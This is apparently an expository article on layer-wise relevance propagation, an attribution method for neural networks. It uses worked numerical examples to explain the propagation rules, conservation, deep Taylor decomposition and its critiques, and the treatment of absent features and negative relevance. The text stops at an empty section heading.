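# Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation and Missing Evidence

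## What layer-wise relevance propagation sets out to explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. Given a trained network and an input, it divides the network's score for that input among the input's features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the laboratory values in a patient's record. Each feature's share is called its relevance. A positive share usually counts as evidence for the output and a negative share as evidence against it. LRP is one of the older attribution methods still in use. These methods give every input feature a number for its part in one prediction.

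Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The team worked largely in Berlin and, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, was led by Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek. They objected that a classifier gives only a yes or no, when its user often wants to know where in the picture the object is or what about it led to the decision. LRP runs on the finished classifier, so it needs no retraining or pixel-by-pixel labels. For images, the results are usually shown as a heatmap, in which colour marks the relevance of each pixel.

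### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of simple units, the neurons. For a given input every neuron passes on one number, its activation. In the lowest layer the activations are just the input values. Higher up, a neuron j takes the activation a_i of each neuron i that feeds into it, multiplies it by a weight w_ij that belongs to that connection, sums the products, adds a constant b_j (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice for that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

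a_j = ReLU(Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay put, and only the activations differ from one input to the next.

Suppose a neuron receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −1.2, and its bias is 0.4. The products are 1 and −1.2, so the total with the bias is 0.2, which the neuron outputs. If the second activation rises to 2, the total becomes 1 − 2.4 + 0.4 = −1, and the neuron outputs 0. So the more active a neuron with a negative outgoing weight is, the more it lowers the total of the neuron above it. The product a_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, written z_ij.

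The top layer of a classifier holds one number per class, called the class score or logit. Most classifiers then apply a softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. Explanations usually start from the logit, because each probability depends on the logits of all the classes. In a two-class example with a logit of 2 for "setter" and 0 for "spaniel", the probability of "setter" is about 0.88. If the spaniel logit rises to 2, that probability falls to 0.5, although the setter logit is unchanged. In the set-up of Bach and colleagues, the output is a real number that is positive when the classifier detects the object and negative when it does not. Uncertainty is greatest at zero, and relevance accounts for the output's distance from zero.

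### Contribution, sensitivity and removal

The question behind LRP is how much each feature of this input added to this score or took from it. For a linear model the answer looks easy. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, take a score that is a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, and let each feature's relevance be its own term in the sum, w_i x_i. Take the score 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃ on the input (0.1, 4, 1). The three terms are 0.3, 2 and −1, and they add up to the score of 1.3. (That the shares should add up to the score is the requirement of conservation, which LRP carries over to deep networks layer by layer.)

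Relevance also has a sign. In a classifier that separates urban scenes from everything else, buildings and cars should get positive relevance, and trees or wild animals should get negative relevance. Because x_i is part of the product, a feature's relevance depends on the input, so a feature with the same weight can matter a great deal in one picture and very little in another.

LRP divides the score itself, in whatever units the score has. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* applies LRP to networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. The relevances of all the voxels (the small cubes that make up the scan) sum to the estimated age. A larger brain spreads the same number of years over more voxels, so the researchers had to correct for brain size before comparing one person's map with another's.

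Sensitivity, by contrast, is how much the score would change if a feature changed slightly. In the linear example, the sensitivities are the weights, 3, 0.5 and −1, which are the same for every input. The score is most sensitive to x₁, which made the smallest contribution to it. In a deep network, the sensitivities vary with the input. They are the gradient of the score, and a heatmap of them is called a saliency map. Samek and colleagues object to reading a saliency map as an explanation of the score, because its values do not add up to the score and their signs do not indicate evidence for or against.

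Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found that the two kinds of map differ greatly in practice, at least in a small system where the physics is fully known. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a standard model of chaos. Its state circles one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. Near the crossing region, where two of the three variables, x and y, are close to zero, a tiny nudge decides which lobe comes next, and sensitivity to both variables is high. The researchers also computed Input×Gradient, which multiplies each sensitivity by the feature's value and correlates closely (0.95) with common forms of LRP. Near the crossing region, it gives x and y very little relevance because their values are near zero. Across sampled states, the signed correlation between the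 sensitivity methods and the group that contains LRP was between −0.08 and 0.02. This result comes from one small network with three inputs and may well differ elsewhere, but such a low correlation makes it hard to regard the two kinds of map as approximations of a single "true" explanation.

Another test is to remove a feature, run the network again, and measure the change in the score. In the linear model, setting a feature to zero lowers the score by exactly w_i x_i, so removal and contribution agree. They no longer agree once features interact. Suppose the score is 1 whenever at least one of two features is present, and the input has both. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so the removal test gives each a value of 0. If the score is instead the product x₁x₂, with both features at 1, removing either one reduces the score to 0, so each is worth 1 and together they are worth 2.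 A method that divides a score of 1 between the features can return neither pair of values, because its shares must total 1, and the removal test doesn't determine what those shares should be.

Removal also has practical problems. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, describe occlusion, which hides one patch of an image at a time and records the change in the prediction. It needs no access to the network's internals. But a blacked-out square on a tissue slide doesn't look like tissue, so the network may be reacting to the square rather than to the missing tissue. Patch size matters too, because a large patch can hide several features at once, while a small one gives noisy estimates.

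Still, researchers use removal to check attribution methods. Samek and colleagues expect that if a map is faithful to the network, disturbing the features it marks as relevant should damage the prediction. This is a reasonable way to check a ranking of the features present in the input, but it is less useful for absent features, which can't be removed. Testing those requires adding the feature and observing how the score changes.

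### What people use it for

Much of LRP's reputation comes from catching networks that get the right answer for a bad reason. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching the people who asked the questions. In a well-known case, a competition-winning image-recognition model recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used techniques built on LRP to show that such shortcuts are also widespread in models that learn without labels.

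In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately set up such a case. They trained a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones and put a watermark in the corner of every photograph, usually bolder on the smiling ones. The heatmaps revealed that the network was using the watermark. On one unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling" and the watermark had negative relevance. A single heatmap can also show no sign of a shortcut, because not every photograph contains it. They therefore also used SpRAy, which sorts large numbers of heatmaps into clusters, though it worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions to the shortcut were very rare.

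In medicine, the inputs are often not images. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the records of 15,726 cancer patients, covering 350 markers, and used LRP to divide each patient's predicted risk among the markers. Positive relevance means that a marker pushed the prediction towards a bad outcome. About a third of the markers (114) received 90% of the relevance. The same value of a marker could count very differently in two patients. For example, a high level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, counted for more when the platelet count was low.

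Some of the results would be alarming if read as medical findings. For instance, a recorded diagnosis of gastritis came out as favourable. Keyl and colleagues suspect that doctors who take the time to record a minor complaint are probably not dealing with an emergency, and that the network learned this pattern. If so, LRP worked as intended, because it explains the network's score, whether or not the network has modelled the disease correctly.

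Researchers have also used LRP on tissue slides, producing slide-level maps for breast and lung cancer. But Innani and colleagues judge that LRP "remains limited to research use" and ask researchers to report exactly which version they ran, since the maps depend on the version.

### A score that depends on something absent

In all these cases the heatmap highlights things in the input, such as a mouth, a watermark or a high laboratory value. Networks can also respond to what is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes Irish setters from other dogs. It can use a setter's snout and feet as evidence, and also the absence of another breed's snout, such as a Sussex spaniel's.

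Hesse and colleagues point to a biological precedent in the fruit fly. According to a standard model of its vision, certain neurons become active when something moves to the right and nothing moves to the left. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so these neurons help the fly distinguish it from something that is only moving to the right. To study the effect in isolation, they built a small network by hand in which one output gives motion in the wanted direction a weight of 1 and motion in the opposite direction a weight of −1.

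Stripped of the fly, that output is a score with two features:

s = A − B

Each feature is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and there is no bias. The four possible inputs give these scores:

| A | B | s = A − B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when A is present and B is absent (A = 1, B = 0). For this input, an attribution method has to divide the score of 1 between the two features.

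B can arguably be left out, because its term in the sum is −1 × 0 and A's term already accounts for the whole score. Any photograph of a setter lacks a spaniel's snout, but it also lacks a fire engine and countless other things, and an explanation could not list them all.

But the first two rows of the table differ only in B, and the score drops from 1 to 0 between them. Someone who learns only that A was present cannot tell which of the two scores the network gave. Doctors often reason from absences, and they can learn more from a missing symptom than from dozens of normal bodily functions. In the study by Keyl and colleagues, LRP assigned favourable relevance to one patient's absence of liver metastases. What relevance, then, should an explanation of the score 1 assign to B?

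## How relevance is passed back through the layers

The basic rule of LRP divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For the score s = A − B with A present and B absent, B contributes 0, so the rule assigns the whole score of 1 to A and nothing to B. In a deep network, LRP repeats this division at every neuron, from the score down to the input. The rule has several versions, which can assign the same feature relevance that differs in sign as well as size.

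### One backward pass

This example uses a network with two inputs (x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1), three hidden ReLU neurons, one output score and no biases.

| Hidden neuron | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Total | Activation | Weight to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| h₃ | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The score is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−2) = 3.

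LRP first sets the relevance of the output neuron to the score, here 3, and then works downwards one layer at a time. Each neuron j sends a message to every neuron i that feeds into it. The message is a part of j's own relevance:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution a_i w_ij, and z_j is the total that neuron j computed before its activation function, bias included. A lower neuron usually feeds several higher ones, so it gets a message from each, and its relevance is their sum:

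R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j)

In the example, h₁, h₂ and h₃ contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the score, so these are their relevances. The input x₁ contributes 3 to h₁ and x₂ contributes −1, for a total of 2. The messages from h₁ are (3/2) × 2 = 3 to x₁ and (−1/2) × 2 = −1 to x₂. Both inputs contribute 1 to h₂, so each receives half of its relevance, 0.5. The neuron h₃ has a relevance of 0, so it passes nothing on. Adding up the messages gives x₁ a relevance of 3.5 and x₂ a relevance of −0.5, which sum to the score of 3.

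The minus sign comes from h₁. Bach and colleagues point out that a message changes sign whenever the contribution and the neuron's total have opposite signs. x₂ lowered h₁, and h₁ counted in favour of the score, so x₂ gets negative relevance through h₁. If h₁ had counted against the score, the message would have been positive.

Real networks also contain operations other than weighted sums, and practitioners have conventions for handling them. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) lists two common ones. Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged, even if the function is a smooth curve rather than a ReLU. Practitioners also merge batch normalisation, which rescales activations, into a neighbouring layer before the backward pass, without changing the network's outputs.

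### Conservation and the bias

The relevances of the inputs added up to the score in this example, and the proof that they must do so is short. Sum the relevance of all the neurons in the lower layer, then swap the order of the two sums:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R_(i←j) = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij) / z_j

Without biases, the contributions to neuron j add up to its total z_j. The fraction is then 1, so the right-hand side is Σ_j R_j, the total relevance of the upper layer. Since this holds at each layer, the relevances at the input add up to the output score. The same argument works for any rule in which the messages from each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance.

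A bias changes this. The contributions now add up to z_j − b_j, so the neuron passes on only a fraction of its relevance:

1 − b_j / z_j

A neuron's inputs together receive a fraction of its relevance, equal to the sum of their contributions divided by the total, which includes the bias. The bias absorbs the rest. If the bias is negative and the total is positive, the fraction exceeds 1 and the inputs get more relevance than the neuron had.

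The fraction can also be negative. The example neuron from the previous section has contributions of 1 and −1.2, a bias of 0.4 and a total of 0.2, so its fraction is 1 − 0.4/0.2 = −1. If its relevance is 0.2, its inputs get 1 and −1.2, which sum to −0.2, and the bias absorbs 0.4. This looks odd but is reasonable, since the neuron would have been off without the bias.

Some implementations use the bias in the forward pass but ignore it when passing relevance back, as Binder and colleagues did in their experiments with the alpha-beta rule. This restores conservation, but with LRP-0 it can reverse the signs of the messages. In the example, the denominator becomes −0.2 instead of 0.2, and the messages become −1 and 1.2. The input that pushed the neuron up now has negative relevance, and the one that pushed it down has positive relevance. In their example of a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues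 instead add an equal share of the bias to each feature's own term, even when the feature's value is zero.

The tidiest way to account for biases is to treat each one as an extra input neuron with its activation fixed at 1. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) do this in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* and find that conservation holds up to rounding error on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. But the bias neurons, which correspond to no pixel, then receive a share of the relevance that depends on the propagation rule. The values in a heatmap therefore need not add up to the score, even when the method conserves relevance exactly.

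### What conservation leaves open

Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints, not as a particular algorithm, and they give a counterexample to show that conservation alone is too weak. For a linear classifier, share out the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term:

R_i = f(x) · |term_i| / Σ_k |term_k|

These shares add up to the score if at least one term is nonzero, so the method conserves relevance. However, it gives every feature the same sign as the prediction.

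For the earlier linear score of 1.3, with terms 0.3, 2 and −1, the counterexample assigns the features relevances of about 0.12, 0.79 and 0.39. The third feature lowered the score by 1, yet its relevance is positive and about three times that of the first. Bach and colleagues call this unrealistic for many classification problems.

They also suggest an ordering constraint. When a neuron's relevance and the sum of its contributions are both positive, a larger positive contribution should get at least as much relevance as a smaller one. This is sensible, but it doesn't exclude the counterexample, which ranks the positive terms correctly and gets only the negative one wrong. How to treat negative contributions is a separate decision, and it accounts for most of the difference between the rules in use.

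### The rules for hidden layers

All the common rules for hidden layers can be compared on the neuron h₁. Its contributions are 3 and −1, and its relevance is 2. In the formulas below, z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z⁻ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and the sums run over all inputs k of neuron j.

| Rule | Message R_(i←j) | To x₁ | To x₂ | Sum |
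|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (z_ij / z_j) · R_j | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.5 | z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj) · R_j | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| z-plus | (z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj) · R_j | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (z_ij + γ z⁺_ij) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z⁺_kj) · R_j | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |

LRP-epsilon keeps the denominator away from zero. When a neuron's total z_j is positive, the rule multiplies all of its LRP-0 messages by z_j / (z_j + ε). With ε at 0.5, a neuron with a total of 2 passes on 80% of its relevance, and a neuron with a total of 0.1 passes on about 17%. A large epsilon therefore also suppresses relevance from weakly active neurons. The missing 0.4 in the table is not assigned to any input.

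The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately. The positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative contributions share −β times it. For the total to come out right, α − β must equal 1. (Bach and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1 and make β negative, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the α = 2, β = 1 of the table.)

β fixes the total negative relevance in advance, so the strength of the negative contributions doesn't affect it. If x₂ had contributed −0.01 to h₁ instead of −1, and the neuron's relevance were still 2, x₂ would still get −2. The formula also has a gap when all of a neuron's contributions are positive, as in h₂. No input receives the −β share, so with α = 2 the neuron would pass on twice its relevance. An implementation has to treat such neurons separately.

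The z-plus rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. It passes relevance only to inputs that raised the neuron's activation and gives none to those that lowered it, so a positive score yields a map with no negative values.

The gamma rule lies between LRP-0 and z-plus, and it increases the positive contributions before dividing. At γ = 0 it is LRP-0, with messages of 3 and −1. At γ = 10 the messages are about 2.06 and −0.06, and as γ grows they approach the 2 and 0 of z-plus. Gamma and epsilon both send 2.4 to x₁ in the table, but this is a coincidence. Epsilon shrinks both messages and keeps their ratio at 3 to −1, whereas gamma changes it to 6 to −1.

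One feature is common to the whole table. Every numerator contains the contribution a_i w_ij, so a neuron with an activation of zero gets no relevance under any of these rules, whatever its weight. (Some special rules for the input layer work differently.)

### LRP-0 and the gradient

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives exactly the same relevances as Input×Gradient. To see why, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, R_j = a_j c_j. At the output, the relevance is the score itself, so the factor is 1. Going down one layer, LRP-0 gives

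R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · R_j / z_j

When a ReLU neuron is on, its activation equals its total, so R_j / z_j is just c_j. When it is off, its relevance is zero and it sends nothing. That leaves

c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j, summed over the neurons j that are on

Ordinary backpropagation computes gradients this way. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. So c_i is the gradient of the score with respect to a_i, and R_i is the activation times that gradient.

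In the small network, multiplying each input by the rate at which the score changes with it gives the same relevances as sending messages. The score changes with x₁ at a rate of 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the relevance of x₁ is 1.75 × 2 = 3.5. The score changes with x₂ at a rate of −1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the relevance of x₂ is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

The proof assumes that a neuron's activation equals its total while it is on. This is true of ReLU neurons, but many newer networks don't use ReLU. Gibaru and Nyiri report that the equivalence doesn't hold on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. The equivalence also fails if the backward pass leaves out the biases, because the denominator is then no longer the neuron's total.

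Where the equivalence holds, LRP-0 shares the gradient's weaknesses. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2.99, and its weight to the score is 1. Its total and its relevance are both 0.01, and LRP-0 sends messages of 3 and −2.99. If the second contribution falls to −3.01, the neuron turns off and both messages drop to zero, although the score changes by only 0.01. Under z-plus, the message to the first input would go from 0.01 to 0, with no jump. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect on VGG-16 by adding a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.00001. It changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, and the maps from the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%. The 1.5% change is hardly visible in a heatmap, but it is large for such a small disturbance.

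### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP-0 has a simple rationale in proportional sharing, but the other rules look more like repairs. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon and colleagues (2015) proposed a common derivation for several of them.

It starts from the first-order Taylor formula. If a function f is linear between a point x̃ and the input x, then

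f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

If x̃ is a root of f, meaning f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum add up to f(x), and each term can serve as the relevance of one feature. The root acts as a reference input, because a feature's relevance depends on how far its value in x is from its value in x̃.

Applying the formula to a whole network is impractical because a suitable root is hard to find and the gradient of a deep network is noisy. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply it to one neuron at a time, where roots are easy to find, and pass the results down.

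The neuron h₁ computes 1.5x₁ − x₂, so any point where 1.5x₁ equals x₂ is a root. LRP-0 corresponds to the root (0, 0). From there to the input (2, 1), x₁ changes by 2 and x₂ by 1, and multiplying these changes by the weights gives relevances of 3 and −1. The z-plus rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero at (2/3, 1). x₁ has changed by 4/3, which gives it a relevance of 2, and x₂ hasn't changed, so its relevance is 0. The gamma rule with γ = 1 lowers both inputs, but x₁ proportionally more, and reaches the root (0.4, 0.6). The changes of 1.6 and 0.4 give relevances of 2.4 and −0.4. These values match the table of rules.

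Each of these roots comes from lowering the inputs in proportion to their own values, so an absent feature, whose input is already zero, stays at zero. Its relevance is zero because its value is the same at the root as in the input. A root at which B was present would give B nonzero relevance.

The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 fits the derivation less well. The derivation requires a root that the layer could receive as input, but to produce the rule's messages of 4 and −2, the root would have to be (−2/3, −1). If the two inputs were activations of ReLU neurons, they could never take these negative values.

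A further difficulty arises above the first hidden layer, where the quantity to decompose is a neuron's relevance, which depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues assume that this relevance equals the neuron's activation times a positive constant. The constant cancels out of the formula, so the rules for a single neuron also apply to deep networks, with no need to search for roots.

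Later reviews and applications cited this derivation as a reason to trust LRP. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that it does not justify that trust. Their main objection concerns the root chosen at each layer. They prove that if the root stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the whole decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root, which is close to what deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the root moves with the input, the result also depends on how it moves. The theory puts almost no limit on that movement, so a suitable choice of moving roots could justify any heatmap.

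They also object that the roots are often in the wrong place. A ReLU network is linear within certain regions of its input space, and its gradient can change abruptly between regions. The Taylor formula is exact only if the root and the input lie in the same region, and the rules don't ensure this. In the small network, h₃ is off at the input (2, 1). At the z-plus root for h₁, which is (2/3, 1), h₃ has a total of 1/3, so it is on and the gradient of the score is different.

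Sixt and Landgraf tested this on a random three-layer network with ten neurons per layer and 1,000 random inputs. Every rule they tried produced some roots outside the input's region. Some roots gave exactly the same output as the input, so comparing the input with them could not explain the output.

A tiny, untrained network like that one is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it is little evidence of how badly a trained classifier would fare. The objection also doesn't affect the arithmetic, so the messages still add up and the one-neuron calculations above are still exact. But the rules can no longer be said to follow from a theory of the whole network, so each rule has to be justified by how it performs in tests.

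### Why practitioners mix rules

The proof of conservation treats each layer separately, so a practitioner can use a different rule in each. Most do, because each rule has a drawback when used throughout. LRP-0 brings in the noise of the gradient. The z-plus rule produces smooth maps, but in a deep network they can look almost the same whichever class they explain. Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens because each z-plus layer averages relevance with non-negative weights, and after many such averages little remains of the differences at the top of the network.

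The usual choice of rules comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview by several of LRP's developers (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019). It uses LRP-0 near the output, epsilon in the middle layers and gamma near the input. Single neurons near the output often contribute to several classes, and LRP-0 keeps those classes apart because it stays close to the gradient. In the middle layers, epsilon filters out small, erratic relevances. Near the input, gamma spreads relevance over whole features, where LRP-0 would scatter it over isolated pixels.

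In 2020, Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested another combination, which uses z-plus in the convolutional layers (the ones that scan an image for local patterns) and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers above them. The resulting maps did change with the class. But Sixt and Landgraf point out that the fully connected layers can only scale the z-plus map up or down, region by region. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 × 8 grid, changing the class can rescale 64 patches of the map, but the pattern inside each patch stays much the same. They add that the combination works only because convolutional layers mix little information between distant parts of the image, so there is no reason to expect it to work in other kinds of network.

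They also find the reasons given for the usual recipe rather vague. The 2019 overview itself advises users to inspect the network's layers and consider which kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. This is practical advice for a presentation, but a dubious way to decide whether the map should show negative evidence. A map without negative values is easier to read, but the network may still have relied on negative evidence.

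### Tuning and rederiving the rules

Recent work by Binder and colleagues tries to justify the choice of rule by bounding how large relevance can become as it passes through the layers. They prove that, under the alpha-beta rule with a starting relevance of 1, the positive relevances t layers down add up to at most 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t. This bound doesn't depend on the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient grows with them. With β = 0, which is the z-plus rule, all relevances lie between 0 and 1.

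With β = 1, positive and negative relevance can both grow quickly from layer to layer. A relevance of 1 can split into totals of 2 and −1 after one layer, 5 and −4 after two, and 14 and −13 after three. The sum is 1 each time, so checking conservation does not reveal the large values of opposite sign in the map.

The gamma rule has a different problem, which is that its denominator can be zero or close to it. Take a neuron with contributions of 1 and −3 that is active only because of its bias. The denominator is then (1 + γ) − 3 = γ − 2, so the rule divides by zero at γ = 2. At γ = 2.1, a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 31 and −30. Binder and colleagues show that the messages stay bounded if γ is greater than 1 and, at every neuron with some positive contribution, the positive contributions multiplied by √γ outweigh the negative ones. In this example, the condition holds when γ is above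 9, and at γ = 10 the messages are 1.375 and −0.375. The γ needed therefore depends on the network and the input, and a value that suits one model may be far too small for another.

They also tested how stable the maps are. They made many slightly altered copies of each of 1,000 photographs by adding noise or shifting the colours, averaged the maps over 25 to 100 copies, and compared two such averages for the same photograph. For three image classifiers, the two averages differed far less with the alpha-beta rule than with gradient maps, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Much of this gap arose because gradient maps contain larger numbers. After the researchers rescaled the maps to equal length, the factor was mostly below ten, and in a few comparisons the alpha-beta rule had no advantage.

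The revised version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which Binder and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, reports worse results for gamma than the 2025 version. With added noise and γ = 100, the 2025 version reported that gamma averages were over a thousand times more stable than gradient averages on the classifier EfficientNet-V2-S. In the 2026 supplement, they are several times less stable than gradient averages. Denominators close to zero would produce this kind of instability. With lifted gamma, a variant that tunes itself automatically, the averages are again more stable than gradient averages, by a factor of several hundred or more. The supplement also reports removal tests on 1,000 images, in which the maps became less faithful to the network when β was too high or γ too low. For one transformer-based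 classifier, γ = 10 was too low and γ = 1,000 was appropriate, so a moderate-looking value such as γ = 1 may be well outside the safe range.

Other researchers have looked for a single principle behind the rules. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) recasts the backward pass as a two-player game on the network's graph, and obtains both the gradient and the whole alpha-beta family from particular equilibria. Gibaru and Nyiri (November 2026) use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities between places. They treat relevance as a flow through the active connections, in which whatever enters a neuron must also leave it. From these flows, they select the one that matches a template taken from the forward pass.

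For z-plus, one can picture the template as a random walk from the score down to the input. At each neuron, the walk moves to one of the neurons below with a probability proportional to that neuron's positive contribution. A feature's relevance is the score times the probability that the walk ends there. In the small network, the walk goes to h₁ with probability 2/3 and from there always to x₁. It goes to h₂ with probability 1/3 and from there to either input with equal probability. So it ends at x₁ with probability 5/6 and at x₂ with probability 1/6, which gives relevances of 2.5 and 0.5. LRP-0 gave 3.5 and −0.5, so the relevance of x₂ has changed sign. To recover LRP-0, Gibaru and Nyiri use the signed contributions as the template. This amounts to allowing negative probabilities, so they have to extend the theory to cover them.

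This account is more careful than deep Taylor decomposition and doesn't depend on roots, but it doesn't determine which rule to use either. Each classical rule fits its own template perfectly, so choosing a rule now requires choosing a template.

The framework does make new rules easy to write down. In one of them, each neuron has its own α, equal to its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer. The positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance, and the negative contributions share the remaining 1 − α. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, this rule did best of those tested on a faithfulness measure based on disturbing the input. It also uses signs in an unfamiliar way, because an input that lowers a neuron's activation can get positive relevance. If the most active neuron in the layer were twice as active as h₁, the α of h₁ would be 0.5, and its relevance of 2 would split into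 1 for x₁, which raised its activation, and 1 for x₂, which lowered it.

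## Negative relevance and the rules that discard it

Bach and colleagues require positive relevance to mean evidence for the structure that the classifier detects, and negative relevance to mean evidence against it. In a deep network, the sign of a feature's relevance depends on every neuron between the feature and the score. Some rules never assign negative relevance when the score is positive.

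### Where the minus sign comes from

Under LRP-0, three signs determine the sign of a message: those of the contribution, the neuron's total and the neuron's relevance. In a ReLU network only neurons with a positive total have any relevance to pass on, and hidden activations are never negative. For an active neuron i, that leaves

sign(R_(i←j)) = sign(w_ij) · sign(R_j)

Each negative weight on a path from the score to a hidden neuron flips the sign of the relevance that arrives by that path, so one negative weight makes the relevance negative and two make it positive again.

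Suppose a network that scores "setter" has a hidden neuron h that responds to spaniels and feeds into the score with a weight of −1. Curly ears contribute 3 to h and a red coat contributes −1, so h has a total of 2 and a relevance of −2. The ears receive a relevance of (3/2) × (−2) = −3 and the coat receives (−1/2) × (−2) = 1. The coat's relevance is positive because it reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the setter score. In this case, the relevance matches the effect of removing the coat, which would raise h to 3 and lower the score by 1.

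The coat gets this credit only while h stays on. If the coat contributed −4, h would be off and would pass no relevance down, even though the coat would then be preventing the score from falling by 3.

Bach and colleagues deliberately don't make such sign changes a requirement, so a rule that drops them still counts as LRP.

### Two meanings of one colour

"This counts against the class" is different from "something the class needs is missing", but a heatmap can show both in the same blue. Take a linear score for the handwritten digit 9, with ink coded as 1 and blank paper as −1. A pixel at the top of the loop has a weight of 1, because a 9 needs ink there. A pixel at the lower left has a weight of −1, because ink there suggests an 8. Now suppose the writer left the top open and put a stray mark at the lower left. The relevances are

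- top of the loop, blank: 1 × (−1) = −1
- lower left, inked: −1 × 1 = −1

Adding ink at the first pixel or erasing it at the second would raise the score. The heatmap alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the reader has to look at the digit too. If blank paper were coded as 0, the missing stroke would get a relevance of 0 and only the stray mark would show up.

### What z-plus gives up, and why people use it

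LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 can all produce negative relevance from a positive score. The z-plus rule can't, and from a negative score it gives a map with no positive values.

In the setter example, the z-plus rule assigns h no relevance because h contributes negatively to the score. Suppose the other neurons contribute 5 and h contributes −2, so the score is 3. The other neurons share the 3 in the same proportions as they would have shared 5 if h had been off. Once the map is put on a common colour scale, it no longer shows the effect of h.

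Z-plus is favored partly because its maps are stable and easy to read, and partly because methods of this kind do well in tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, tested several LRP variants on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. The LRP variants were substantially better at finding the influential regions than the gradient, Input×Gradient and integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input).

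The gamma rule, which shrinks negative contributions without removing them, also does well at locating objects. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest value in a map falls on the object. After they averaged all the maps over the same 16 × 16-pixel cells, gamma was among the leading methods on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a transformer-based model.

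But most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that marks that object will do well in both tests, even if it would mark the same object for any other class.

### Maps that barely depend on the class

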